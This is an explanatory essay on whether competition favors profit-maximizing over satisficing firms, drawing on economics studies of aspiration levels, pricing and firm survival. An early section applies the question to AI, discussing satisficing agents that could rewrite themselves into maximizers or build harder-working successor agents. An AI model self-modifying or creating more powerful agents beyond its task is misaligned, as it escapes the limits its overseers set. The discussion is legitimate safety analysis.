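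1.05*ᵗ* / (1.05*ᵗ* + 1.04*ᵗ*)

| Periods | Maximizing firm's capital | Satisficing firm's capital | Maximizing firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 52% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 62% |
| 100 | 132 | 51 | 72% |
| 200 | 17,293 | 2,551 | 87% |

An observer might not notice a difference of one percentage point in performance after ten periods, but after 200 it has produced a dominant firm. The satisficing firm's capital has grown to more than 2,500 times what it was, yet the firm has become a minor part of the economy. The process is slow if maximizers start out rare. From 1 percent of the total, they would need about 480 periods to reach half. A period might be a year for a factory but much less for software that a company can copy in an afternoon.

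The calculation rests on strong assumptions. It assumes constant returns, so the larger firm never runs short of equally good investments. It also assumes that both firms reinvest all their profits. If the maximizing firm paid a fifth of its profits to shareholders, it too would grow at 4 percent and lose its advantage. The calculation also leaves out the risk of ruin and any regulation. A 1 percent chance per period of losing everything would reduce the maximizing firm's expected growth to just under 4 percent (1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395), and a tax or liability rule that reduced maximizers' growth by one percentage point would also cancel their advantage. Blume and Easley note that Nelson and Winter's model also assumes fixed prices and equal access to technology, and that later formal tests found selection for maximizers only under some conditions.

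The possibility of ruin is especially relevant to AI. If hard optimization of a proxy can work well for a long time and then fail badly, it produces both the maximizing firm's 5 percent and its chance of ruin. A comparison of growth rates before the failure includes only the 5 percent.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers could, at significant expense, create practice problems that penalize an AI for doing too much, trying harder than a problem requires, or persisting when the effort is out of proportion. They guess that actual companies would not do this, because it would reduce the profits from tenacious agents such as OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers.

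*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the same website, says labs are making their AIs more agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. It cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year. This is good evidence of demand for AI that takes initiative. It is weaker evidence of demand for maximizers, because an employer can want a worker who needs no supervision but stops when the job is done.

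The prediction can be checked because companies publish a good deal about how they train their models. It contains two claims, one about what companies do and one about why. If competing companies pay to train their models against overdoing tasks, and customers prefer the result, both claims are wrong. If a company does so for safety and loses business, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about what companies do but right that such training is bad for business. If no company does it, the reason might be lost profit, but such training might also be too difficult or might not have occurred to anyone.

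Penalizing long answers to cut computing costs doesn't necessarily train a model against going hard, because the model may still pursue its goal as forcefully as the shorter answer allows. Penalizing a coding agent for rewriting files that the user never mentioned is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Customers would probably welcome that, which suggests that some forms of restraint are worth paying for.

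### Instability from within

Yudkowsky and Soares put their point about profit in parentheses, and their main objection to lazy AI would apply even if no company were trying to make money. Armstrong made an early version of it in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Compare two agents that are identical except that one maximizes a utility function *U* and the other satisfices it. The maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. Therefore:

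*E*(*U*, if the maximizer acts) ≥ *E*(*U*, if the satisficer acts)

If the satisficer could reach its aspiration level, the maximizer could too, so turning itself into a maximizer is an acceptable plan for the satisficer, provided the change itself uses few resources. For an agent that can modify its own code, making this change may be easier than carrying out a complicated strategy. Armstrong's one exception is when others penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer.

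A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally, whose target is an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and she gets ten if she refuses them. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will refuse the nine and get ten, which raises her expected total to 9.

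Another commenter pointed out that if Sally chose a whole strategy in advance instead of one move at a time, she could plan to refuse the nine and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong concluded that such an agent would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. Sally would, but only because nothing short of maximizing reaches her target, and with a target of 8.5 she could stay as she was.

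### Indifference is not a drive

The title of Armstrong's post overstates what the inequality proves. If remaining a satisficer also meets the aspiration level, the agent has no reason to change. Several commenters made this objection, and Armstrong replied that staying the same might not meet the level, which is true only in some situations. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, puts the point more carefully. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect. A satisficer approves of building another satisficer but may also approve of building a maximizer, so it is not stable, though this does not mean it would seek to build a maximizer.

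What the agent would actually do is undefined, because "good enough" identifies a set of acceptable plans without saying which to pick. The answer depends on how the designer fills the gap:

| Rule for choosing among acceptable plans | When the agent builds a maximizer |
|---|---|
| Take the first one found | When that plan comes up before any other acceptable one |
| Take one at random | About as often as such plans occur in the acceptable set |
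| Take the one that needs least effort | When building a maximizer is easier than doing the job |

Simon's procedure follows the first rule, so a person selling a house stops searching before considering exotic alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares's lazy AI, which might build a harder-working one, follows the third rule. Their argument becomes stronger as AI becomes more capable, because building the harder-working AI takes less effort.

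A satisficer could also do a good deal of maximizing without ever rewriting itself. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that has to paint one car pink and may adopt any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. This rule permits a modest plan, but it also permits an extreme one with a 99.999999 percent chance. At many steps in its reasoning, the AI could take the highest-ranked option just as easily as a random good one.

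Designers can try to specify what happens above the threshold. A quantilizer, also described in *Mild optimization*, picks at random from, say, the top 1 percent of expected outcomes. A satisficer has no reason to avoid rewriting itself as a maximizer, but a quantilizer does, because the change would narrow the outcomes too far. With a single metric, the algorithm in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* lets the agent choose an action freely and then mix in another that moves the expected total in the opposite direction, keeping it within the acceptable range. An agent that starts as a satisficer, with no upper limit except the best achievable total, can come to avoid maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

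Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could instill this kind of restraint deeply enough. They expect even a large international effort to produce a "surface patch" that would fail as the AI grew more capable and modified itself. In their view, planning to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning to push it only a little and never build anything that pushes harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem. Their prediction is about superintelligence, so success with current models could not refute it.

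### How the two arguments combine

A satisficer could rewrite itself into a maximizer even if it were the only AI and had no buyers, and a satisficer that never rewrote itself could still lose all its customers. Evidence that firms thrive without maximizing therefore doesn't show whether a satisficing AI would remain a satisficer.

The two arguments are more troubling together than separately. A satisficer that is indifferent to becoming a maximizer would not resist being retrained to optimize harder, and competition gives its owner a reason to retrain it. Building in more resistance to this change could also make the agent less useful. *Mild optimization* notes that a quantilizer would probably fail to achieve good long-run outcomes that are very unlikely by default, and those may be exactly what an ambitious customer is paying for.

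But commercial pressure can also favor stability. A company that uses an agent to answer customers' questions does not want it to build a more powerful agent, even if it answers the questions well. If buyers, insurers or courts penalize that behavior, Armstrong's exception applies, because a maximizer that others punish may achieve less than a satisficer.

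## How firms and managers satisfice

The argument that competition will produce maximizing AI assumes that settling for "good enough" hurts a company. Yet economists who study how companies make decisions often find managers who do settle. These managers set targets, search for something better mainly when they miss them, and otherwise carry on as before.

Whether this counts against the argument depends on how much profit a firm loses by satisficing. A satisficer with a well-chosen threshold, like the buyer of parts, can do as well as a maximizer, in which case competition does not select against it. But the lost profit is much harder to observe than the procedure a firm uses to make decisions.

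### Cyert and March's theory

The best-known account of how firms satisfice is *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) by Richard Cyert and James March, two colleagues of Simon's. Standard theory treated a firm as a single rational actor and focused on the market as a whole. Cyert and March wanted to explain how a firm actually sets its prices, output and budgets.

They described a firm as a coalition of people who want different things. The sales department wants low prices and full warehouses, the production department wants steady output, and the finance department wants less money tied up in stock. Managers set an acceptable level for each goal and treat these levels as constraints, rather than combining the goals into one quantity to maximize.

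Suppose a furniture company wants at least $50 million in sales, at least $4 million in profit and no more than $6 million of unsold stock. One plan would bring in $52 million in sales and $4.5 million in profit, and leave $5 million of unsold stock. Because it meets all three targets, the managers adopt it without asking whether another plan would raise the profit to $6 million. They also don't have to agree on how much profit a dollar of extra sales is worth. If the goals conflict, the managers can attend to one at a time, perhaps by pushing sales this quarter and clearing stock in the next.

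Failure prompts managers to search for something better. If sales fall short, they first look close to the problem, at small changes to what the sales department already does. Artinger and colleagues explain that the search broadens if nothing nearby works, and that the firm adjusts its aspiration level if the broader search also fails. Sidney Winter later built models in which firms keep a routine until its results become unsatisfactory. The firms Cyert and March describe also avoid predicting the distant future where they can, and rely on rules that respond to recent results.

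Slack is what a company pays its staff, managers and suppliers beyond what it needs to keep them, and it holds this coalition together. In good years, the company provides slack through generous budgets or extra positions, which makes it easier for every department to reach its goals. In bad years, the company can cut these extras and still function.

Suppose the furniture company spends $1 million a year more than it has to. When profit drops from $4.5 million to $3.5 million, managers look for savings, find the million and bring profit back to $4.5 million. But they could have made the same savings before the drop, so the company was not maximizing profit then.

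### How an aspiration level moves

Cyert and March thought that a firm bases its aspiration level on its previous level, its own recent performance and the performance of comparable firms. Luo and Shinkle (2024) describe the usual model as a sum in which each of these has a weight for how much attention the firm gives it:

*Aₜ* = *aAₜ₋₁* + *bPₜ₋₁* + *cRₜ₋₁*

*Aₜ* is the aspiration level in period *t*, *P* is the firm's own performance and *R* is its rivals' average performance. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1.

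Suppose a company begins with an aspiration level of $10 million in profit but earns only $8 million every year, while its rivals average $12 million. If it ignores the rivals, it might give equal weight to its last aspiration level and its last profit (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5, *c* = 0). If it watches them, the weights might be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Its level for the second year is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 12 = $10.2 million. Three rounds of updating give these results, in millions of dollars:

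| Year | Level if it ignores rivals | Shortfall | Level if it watches rivals | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 10.20 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 8.50 | 0.50 | 10.30 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 0.25 | 10.35 | 2.35 |

The company that ignores its rivals has almost closed the gap without improving. It will soon regard $8 million as good enough and have little reason to search. The company that watches its rivals falls further short each year, so it keeps searching. Rivals can therefore push a satisficer to improve long before it faces bankruptcy, but only if it pays attention to them.

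*Adaptive aspirations and performance heterogeneity* (Blettner, He and colleagues, 2015) studied how German magazines divided their attention from 1972 to 2010. The magazines mostly looked at their own past results and whether they had met their goals. They focused more on their own aspirations early in their life cycle, and also as they or their parent companies aged. When close to bankruptcy, they paid more attention to competitors' performance. A magazine might therefore behave like the first company in the table for years, and like the second only when it nears bankruptcy.

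### Targets and results

In Lant (1992), *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, teams of MBA students and managers from an executive program ran simulated companies in Markstrat, a management game that real companies use for training. Over several rounds, each team made and sold two types of consumer products, set its own sales targets and decided how to allocate its resources. The simulated market was competitive and too complex for the teams to calculate the best strategy.

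Lant compared several explanations of how the teams set their targets. One was rational expectations, which predicts that targets will match the best forecast the teams could make from what they knew. Another was a simple rule in which teams start from the last target and adjust it based on how far the last result exceeded or missed it. The simple rule gave the most robust description, though the teams tended to be too optimistic and did not always adjust in small steps. However, Lant found that this kind of learning might eventually lead to the same behavior as rational choice.

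Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, found a similar pattern in a real company. Units with higher previous targets set higher new ones, and so did units that had done better relative to their targets. But units that had outperformed similar units set lower targets than their own records would suggest, and those that had lagged behind set higher ones.

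These studies explain where targets come from, but Cyert and March also claimed that missing a target leads a firm to change what it does. INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020) reports that this claim had little evidence behind it for 30 years. In 1993 Henrich Greve, now a professor at INSEAD, was examining data on radio stations' market shares and format changes, such as a switch from news to country music. The data were for an unrelated dissertation, but Greve realized they could be used to test the theory.

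In the resulting 1998 study, Greve compared each station's performance with two aspiration levels, one based on the station's own history and the other on comparable stations. The better a station did relative to these levels, the less likely it was to change its format. This relationship was weaker below the aspiration level than above it, so worse performance made a struggling station only somewhat more likely to change.

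Acquisitions can be an exception to this pattern. Iyer and Miller found in 2008 that companies became less likely to acquire another company as their performance fell below their aspirations. A struggling company may want to change but be unable to pay for an acquisition.

### Maximizers that look like satisficers

A radio station that maximized its profit would also change format more often after poor results, because poor results suggest that another format might do better. Sakhartov and Folta (2013), in *Rationalizing Organizational Change*, tested how easily researchers could mistake maximizing for satisficing. They ran 200 simulations of 100 agents choosing among five strategies over 30 periods. The agents had no aspiration levels. Each one used the past incomes from every strategy to estimate the probability of different incomes, then picked the strategy with the highest expected utility.

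Sakhartov and Folta then treated the simulated data as if they came from real firms. They calculated aspiration levels from the agents' past incomes with the standard formulas and repeated the earlier studies' statistical tests. The maximizers' data reproduced the main results of Lant, of Mezias and colleagues and of Greve, including Greve's finding that the relationship is stronger above the aspiration level, which would have seemed unlikely to arise by chance.

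The tests failed because aspirations and expectations both depend on past performance. A sales target could be what a team considers good enough or its best guess of what it will sell. The simulation makes the earlier studies much weaker evidence of satisficing than they appeared to be, though Sakhartov and Folta stress that it does not invalidate them.

A better test would include the alternatives a firm turned down. For a radio station, that might mean estimating the audience it could expect with each other format. A satisficer with good results would keep its format even if another looked better, while a maximizer would switch. Sakhartov and Folta added such a measure to their tests, which then correctly identified groups made up entirely of maximizers or entirely of satisficers. In a group that was 40 percent maximizers, however, the measure failed to detect them, though other tests did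 better. Real industries may well be mixed in this way.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by observing the procedure itself instead of inferring it from results.

### Used-car prices

Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, followed two types of car for 15 months on Europe's largest online market for used cars. They grouped cars whose advertised features were identical apart from the price, and separately interviewed 55 dealers. Of the 628 dealers whose prices they analyzed, 97 percent used a version of the procedure Simon described for selling a house. The dealer sets a fairly high price, holds it for a fixed time, cuts it if the car has not sold, and repeats this until it sells.

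The asking price is the dealer's aspiration level, and the first customer willing to pay it gets the car. The dealer needs only a starting price, the time between price changes and the size of each change. The dealer does not need to forecast how customers or competitors will behave.

It also explains a price difference that one of the researchers noticed while shopping at the world's largest BMW used-car dealership. Two virtually identical cars had the same age and mileage, but one was more than 10 percent cheaper. If a dealer lists a car at €30,000 and cuts the price by €1,600 every 30 days, the car costs €26,800 on day 65. An identical car that arrived on day 50 still costs €30,000 then, because its first 30 days are not over.

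A dealer who used all the available information would probably not price the cars this way, because two months without a buyer for the first car suggests weak demand for the second too. Dealers could still be maximizing if some buyers compare prices and others don't, since a range of prices can earn money from both groups. The economist Hal Varian's 1980 equilibrium model works like this, and it fits the overall spread of prices in the market well. But it does not predict the high starting prices, the long periods without a change or the different prices for identical cars at one dealership.

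Dealers also adapted the rule to local conditions, holding a price for less time where they had more competitors or more people lived nearby. This makes sense because a dealer who has more potential buyers and sees more competing offers finds out sooner that a price is too high.

Artinger and Gigerenzer report early evidence that dealers who are uncertain about demand can earn more with a satisficing rule than with the equilibrium strategy. This may be partly because a dealer sees too few comparable sales to estimate demand reliably. The study is therefore strong evidence that dealers satisfice but poor evidence that satisficing loses them money. If the rule does earn them more, Friedman would expect competition to spread it.

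### Good enough locations

For *Success from Satisficing and Imitation*, Berg (2010) interviewed 49 business owners and senior managers in the Dallas area about how they had chosen a location. All had risked substantial amounts of their own money, on projects ranging from gas stations to prominent office towers. They could have used databases and computer searches to compare thousands of sites, but twenty considered three and nine considered only one.

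All 49 mentioned a threshold that the location had to meet. Investors in shopping malls wanted 80 percent of the space occupied within a year. Owners of gas stations and convenience stores wanted an annual return of at least 10 percent within one or two years. One prominent developer noticed a large piece of empty land on the way to play golf, calculated that it could return at least 20 percent a year within two or three years, and went ahead.

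Only two people described anything like maximizing, and both also described a threshold. Six others used the word "maximize" to describe satisficing. One of them tried to "maximize" the return on capital so that it always stayed above 10 percent. Surveys that simply ask managers whether they maximize profit may therefore be misleading.

The owners reported that returns had met their expectations in 47 percent of cases and exceeded them in 37 percent. Berg found that owners who wanted fewer kinds of information were more likely to meet or exceed their expectations. However, these results compare each owner's return with what that owner had expected. An owner who expected 10 percent and earned 12 would count as a success even if a nearby site would have earned 20. Berg also chose well-placed business owners, so we can learn little from the sample about people who used the same methods and failed.

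### The cost of deciding

An economist could accept everything Berg's interviewees said and still call them maximizers. Like the buyer collecting quotes, an owner should stop looking when assessing another site would cost more than the expected gain, and a threshold is a convenient way to decide when that is. Simon himself wrote in 1978 that choosing by adaptive aspiration levels might, in the long run, be equivalent to choosing optimally once search costs are included.

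Berg considered this objection. A few owners did say that looking at more properties wouldn't have been worth it. But none had estimated the benefit of looking further or what their time was worth, although they readily quoted figures for annual returns. Berg adds that finding the best point to stop would mean comparing every possible length of search, which would itself take time and effort. Artinger and colleagues cite a similar argument from the economist John Conlisk. If thinking takes effort, working out how much to think also takes effort, and so does working out how much effort to spend on that, without end.

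These replies make it unlikely that the owners calculated the best stopping point, but they may still have reached it, or come close, through experience or imitation. According to Artinger and colleagues, people in experiments can approximate an optimal stopping rule if they have a chance to learn. Imitation was common in Dallas, where 41 of the 49 wanted to be near businesses that were already active.

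Experience is a more convincing explanation for the car dealers than for the developers. A dealer sells many cars and soon finds out whether a price was too high. A developer chooses relatively few sites, waits years for the results and never learns what the rejected sites would have earned.

How much searching is worthwhile also depends on how long its results last. Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025) note that earlier work found that lower aspiration levels lead to the best long-run performance in more turbulent environments. If a company spends $100,000 to find a method that saves $10,000 a month, it gains only if the method stays useful for more than ten months. If its market changes twice a year, keeping its present method may be the most profitable choice.

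This objection does not undermine the findings about procedure. Berg's owners decided by thresholds and the dealers followed a timetable, whether or not those methods were the most profitable available. However, neither study shows that they gave up profit by doing so.

The case that satisficing loses profit is stronger when a company searches for improvements only after failing. If the furniture company could find $1 million of savings in a bad year, a profit maximizer would have wanted them in a good year too, unless they were harder to find then. The magazine could presumably have studied its competitors before it was close to bankruptcy. The effort of deciding might explain the delay if managers are busier in good years, but that effort would have to differ greatly between good and bad years to explain why trouble makes such a difference.

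Berg also describes how Starbucks overlooked profitable locations for years. The company relied on forecasts that gave heavy weight to neighborhood income, although it had almost no data from stores in poor areas. A joint venture then opened stores in underserved neighborhoods, including Harlem, and found that they could be profitable. Starbucks had evidently failed to maximize its profit, but a bad forecast was at least partly responsible. A company that used the same forecast to search for the highest-scoring location would have made the same mistake.

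### Taxi drivers' income targets

The clearest potential example of satisficing that costs money involves individuals rather than firms. In 1997 the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues hypothesized that New York taxi drivers stop work once they have earned a target income for the day. A driver who did this would go home early on busy days and work late on quiet ones.

Suppose the driver's daily target is $240. Reaching it takes six hours on a busy day, at $40 an hour, and 12 hours on a quiet day, at $20 an hour. Over the two days, the driver earns $480 for 18 hours of work. Working nine hours each day would bring in $540, so the target costs the driver $60.

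The economist Henry Farber disputed that drivers behave this way. *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008) found that drivers might have a target, but that it would have to vary a lot from day to day for the same driver, and that most shifts ended before the driver reached it. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015) used records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, as standard theory predicts, even when the higher earnings were unexpected.

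Artinger and colleagues reply that hourly earnings are barely predictable. In earlier work, they had tested how well two utility-maximizing models and four satisficing rules predicted when drivers would end their shifts. For the vast majority of drivers, the best predictor was a rule to stop after a fixed number of hours or a fixed amount of income.

The $60 loss in the example assumes that the driver can recognize a busy day and expect it to stay busy. If a good hour is a poor predictor of the next one, a driver who goes home after reaching the target gives up much less, and an income target might be a reasonable way to balance money and leisure. The reply makes satisficing more plausible by reducing the income lost, so taxi drivers become a weaker example of people who lose money by settling.

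It also leaves some of the disagreement unresolved. A driver who follows a rule to stop after a fixed number of hours is hard to distinguish from a maximizer who gets tired. If drivers work longer when earnings are high, as Farber found, they must be able to recognize good periods to some extent. Artinger and colleagues have a good case that many drivers follow simple rules, but Farber's results are strong evidence against the claim that most of them stop at a daily income target.

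Farber also found that new drivers whose hours responded less to earnings were more likely to leave the industry. Those who stayed quickly learned to work more when driving paid better. Some drivers may well begin with a costly rule, but experience and the departure of drivers who respond less to earnings seem to make such rules less common.

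## Whether firms that fall short of maximum profit survive

The departure of some taxi drivers fits Friedman's argument, but many companies earn less than they could for years and stay in business.

Firms can fall short of maximum profit without satisficing. Their managers may not know of a better method, may be unable to pay for it, or may work for a family that wants more from the firm than money. But whatever the reason, the size of a surviving firm's shortfall shows how much profit a firm can forgo without being driven out by competition, and a satisficing firm could survive with the same shortfall.

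### One price for every store

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers and competition vary widely from store to store. A chain could earn more by raising prices where its customers are rich or have nowhere else to shop. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how strongly shoppers in different stores respond to prices, calculated the most profitable prices from this, and found that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year by not charging them.

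An example shows how a chain can get many prices wrong and lose little profit. Suppose the chain has two stores and buys an item for $1. At a price of *p* dollars, the store in a rich neighborhood sells 500 − 100*p* units a week, and the store in a poorer neighborhood sells 400 − 100*p*.

| Pricing | Profit in rich area | Profit in poorer area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 in the rich area, $2.50 in the poorer one | $400.00 | $225.00 | $625.00 |
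| $2.75 in both | $393.75 | $218.75 | $612.50 |

Both prices in the second row are wrong by 25 cents, but the chain loses only 2 percent of its profit, because profit changes slowly near its peak. A loss this small would also take a long time to matter. If a maximizing rival grew at 5 percent per period, a chain with 2 percent less profit to reinvest would grow at 4.9 percent. If both started with equal capital, the rival would hold 52 percent of their combined capital after 100 periods, compared with 72 percent if the chain had grown at 4 percent.

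Selection also requires firms to differ. When most chains charge the same prices in all their stores, few of them face a rival that has gained an advantage by varying its prices. They would lose this protection if one large chain began setting prices store by store and took business from the rest.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that differences in average prices between chains were broadly consistent with the profit-maximizing benchmark. The chains seem to choose a sensible overall price level for their customers but neglect finer adjustments. Among possible explanations, DellaVigna and Gentzkow highlight managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image. Inertia fits satisficing well, since managers with acceptable profits have little reason to rethink their prices. But concern for the brand is consistent with maximizing, because shoppers who learn they pay more than people across town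 may go elsewhere.

A maximizer might also charge the same price in every store because demand in a single store is hard to estimate, and a chain that tried to set local prices might set many of them badly. Uniform pricing may also soften competition, because rivals have less to fear from local price cuts. If these reasons matter, the chains could never have earned all of the missing $16 million, and the estimate overstates what their pricing costs them.

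### Well-managed and badly managed firms

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, surveyed management practices at 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Firms with higher management scores tended to be more productive and more profitable, and to survive at higher rates. But management quality varied widely within each country, and there was a long tail of extremely badly managed firms.

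*Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, by Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, describes the project after it had grown to more than 10,000 organizations in 20 countries. In the double-blind surveys, managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring them, and the interviewers did not know how well the company was doing. American, Japanese and German manufacturers scored best on average, while firms in Brazil, China and India tended to score poorly. *How Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries*, a summary of some of the project's findings, reports that the interviewers scored firms on 18 criteria and that better-managed firms tended to be larger and grow faster.

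The link between good management and survival supports Friedman, and the long tail of badly managed firms suggests that selection is slow or incomplete. Neither finding shows that bad management held these firms back, since already successful companies can more easily afford good managers.

A randomized trial in India avoids this problem. In the trial, published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had consultants introduce better management practices in textile firms. PEDL (2017), a research program on private enterprise in low-income countries, reports that the consulting cost about $250,000 per firm and raised a typical firm's profit by $325,000 in the first year. The firms had survived before the trial without these practices, even though the consulting would have repaid its cost within a year.

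It is less clear why the firms had not already hired the consultants. An owner who has never heard of a practice, or who doubts that it would work, can fail to adopt it while still trying to maximize profit. Others might believe the consultants but lack the $250,000 to pay them in advance. Ignorance and satisficing can also reinforce each other, because a manager who is content with the firm's results has less reason to find out what competitors do differently. The trial measured how much the old methods cost the firms, which would have been the same under any of these explanations.

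### Competition and cheap family money

Bloom and Van Reenen found that poor management was more common among firms that faced weak competition and among family firms that passed control to the eldest son. They calculated that competition and family ownership together account for about half of the tail of badly managed firms, and for up to two-thirds of the American lead over Europe in management quality.

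Infometrics, a New Zealand consultancy, explains in *Measuring the contribution of good management* that competition can reduce the number of badly managed firms in two ways. It drives out weak management teams and pushes the remaining firms to improve. A satisficer that improves under pressure stays in business, but it may have survived by giving up its less demanding standards, much as the magazines close to bankruptcy began to watch their competitors.

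Competition can also shift business toward better firms without closing the others. If a country has two firms of equal size that score 2 and 4 for management, the average score, weighted by employment, is 3. If the better firm employs three-quarters of the workers, the average rises to 3.5, although neither firm's score has changed. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Management as a Technology?*, looked for this effect in data on more than 8,000 firms in 20 countries. The United States had the highest average score, and they attributed about 30 percent of its lead to stronger selection of this kind. Firm size was more closely linked to management quality where labor regulation was weaker and where competition was greater, especially where trade barriers were low.

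These results suggest that how much slack a satisficer has depends heavily on its market. A manufacturer behind a high tariff can tolerate waste that would ruin one exposed to imports. The results do not show that full competition would eliminate the tail, since about half of it has other causes.

Family ownership can protect a firm even in a competitive market. Infometrics notes that a family firm can bring in more cash than it spends while making an economic loss, because its owners in effect subsidize it with cheap capital. For example, a family might have $10 million tied up in a factory that earns $300,000 a year. If the same money could earn $600,000 in other investments of similar risk, the family is giving up $300,000 a year, but the factory still covers its bills without outside funding.

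Such a firm avoids both dangers that Blume and Easley describe. It does not use up its past earnings, because it has no losses in the ordinary sense, and its investors do not withdraw, because they are the family. It can continue as long as the family accepts the lower return, but it is unlikely to become a large part of the economy, since it has little profit to reinvest.

### Owners who choose to close

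Many firms close without going bankrupt, because their owners decide they could do better elsewhere. In *Survival of the fittest*, Gimeno, Folta and colleagues (1997) modeled this decision and tested the model on 1,547 American entrepreneurs with new businesses. An owner carries on as long as the firm's performance stays above a personal threshold. The threshold is higher for people with good alternative jobs, and lower for those who enjoy running a business or would find it hard to change occupation.

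Two imaginary shop owners show how the more successful business can be the one that closes. All the figures are per year:

| | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the shop | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| Pay in the best alternative job | $100,000 | $45,000 |
| Value placed on independence | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of changing occupation | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Threshold for staying open | $85,000 | $30,000 |
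| Decision | Closes | Stays open |

The threshold is the alternative pay minus both the value of independence and the cost of changing. The first owner earns far more from the shop than the second but falls $15,000 short of the threshold, while the second exceeds it by $10,000. Someone who saw only which shops were still open could conclude that the market had favored the worse shop.

This threshold differs from an aspiration level because an owner whose firm falls below it gives up the business instead of looking for improvements. A firm's performance can stay between the two levels for years, while its owner is dissatisfied and looking for improvements but has no reason to close. Both shop owners in the example are maximizing, since each picks the better of two lives. Gimeno's model therefore gives a reason for low-profit firms to persist that does not involve satisficing.

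Family firms also fit the model. Symeonidou, De Tienne and Chirico (2022), in *The persistence of family firms*, followed family and other firms over time and found evidence that family firms had lower thresholds, which made them less likely to exit. They attribute the lower thresholds to families valuing the firm for reasons besides money, such as their identity, their influence over it and the chance to hand it to their children.

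Survival rates are therefore a poor measure of how well a way of doing business works, because they depend on what the owner wants and could do instead as well as on the firm's performance. An investor who cares only about returns would probably have closed the second shop, or replaced its management, long before it ran out of money.

### Whether efficient firms grow faster

Friedman's argument allows inefficient firms to survive, as long as efficient ones outgrow them. In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) tested whether efficient firms do grow faster. They used records of manufacturers with at least 20 employees, covering Italy from 1991 to 2004 and France from 1989 to 2004. They mostly compared firms within narrow industries, such as footwear or machine tools, and measured productivity as value added per employee, roughly what each worker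 adds to the value of the materials a firm buys.

Productivity differed widely among firms in the same industry. Bottazzi and colleagues compared a firm at the 95th percentile of productivity with one at the 5th. In Italy in 1991, the more productive firm produced between 2.8 and 6.0 times as much per worker, depending on the industry. By 2004, the range was 3.3 to 8.6 times. In France, the range went from 2.3 to 9.4 times in 1991 to 2.5 to 13.2 times in 2004. Part of the gap may reflect equipment, since workers with better machines produce more. Even so, competition was evidently not removing differences faster than new ones appeared.

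The study then separated the sources of productivity growth. Imagine an industry with two equally large firms whose productivity is 100 and 60, for an average of 80. If the weaker firm improves to 68, the average rises to 84. It also rises to 84 if neither firm improves but the stronger one's share of the industry grows from 50 to 60 percent. Only the second change involves selection between firms. A third component, the interaction, is positive when the firms that improve also gain share and negative when they lose it. These are the average contributions to productivity growth, in percent:

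| | Improvement within firms | Shifts toward more productive firms | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, shares of employment | 104 | 41 | −45 |
| France, shares of employment | 121 | 63 | −85 |
| Italy, shares of sales | 153 | −30 | −23 |
| France, shares of sales | 89 | 12 | −1 |

Improvement within firms was the largest component in every row. Measured by sales, shifts between firms contributed modestly in France and on average held productivity back in Italy. The shifts looked larger when measured by employment, but the interaction more than cancelled them, because the firms that improved most tended to shrink. Some of that may just be restructuring, since a firm that lays off workers often becomes both smaller and more productive. The figures also varied widely between industries and years.

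Bottazzi and colleagues found that more productive firms were clearly more profitable, but neither productivity nor profitability predicted a firm's growth well. Differences in productivity typically accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in growth rates, and differences in profitability for about 5 percent in most industries. Averaging the figures over four- or five-year periods did not strengthen these relationships. With the averaged figures, the relationship between productivity and growth was statistically indistinguishable from zero in about half of the industries.

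Efficiency brought these firms higher profits, but they did not reliably expand, perhaps partly because they paid the profits out to shareholders. This is a problem for the argument that maximizers win by reinvesting their profits.

However, a factor that explains very little of the variation in firms' growth can still decide the outcome in the long run. Suppose half of an industry's firms grow at 5 percent a year on average and the other half at 4 percent, while luck typically moves each firm's growth by 20 points in either direction. The one-point advantage accounts for less than a tenth of 1 percent of the variation in annual growth. Nobody could see it in a single firm's results, but luck largely averages out across thousands of firms. After 100 years, the faster-growing half could expect to hold about 72 percent of the industry. Bottazzi and colleagues had about 15 years of data and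 acknowledge that they cannot assess what happens over several decades. This also helps reconcile their results with the finding that better-managed firms grow faster, since a real association may explain only a little of the variation.

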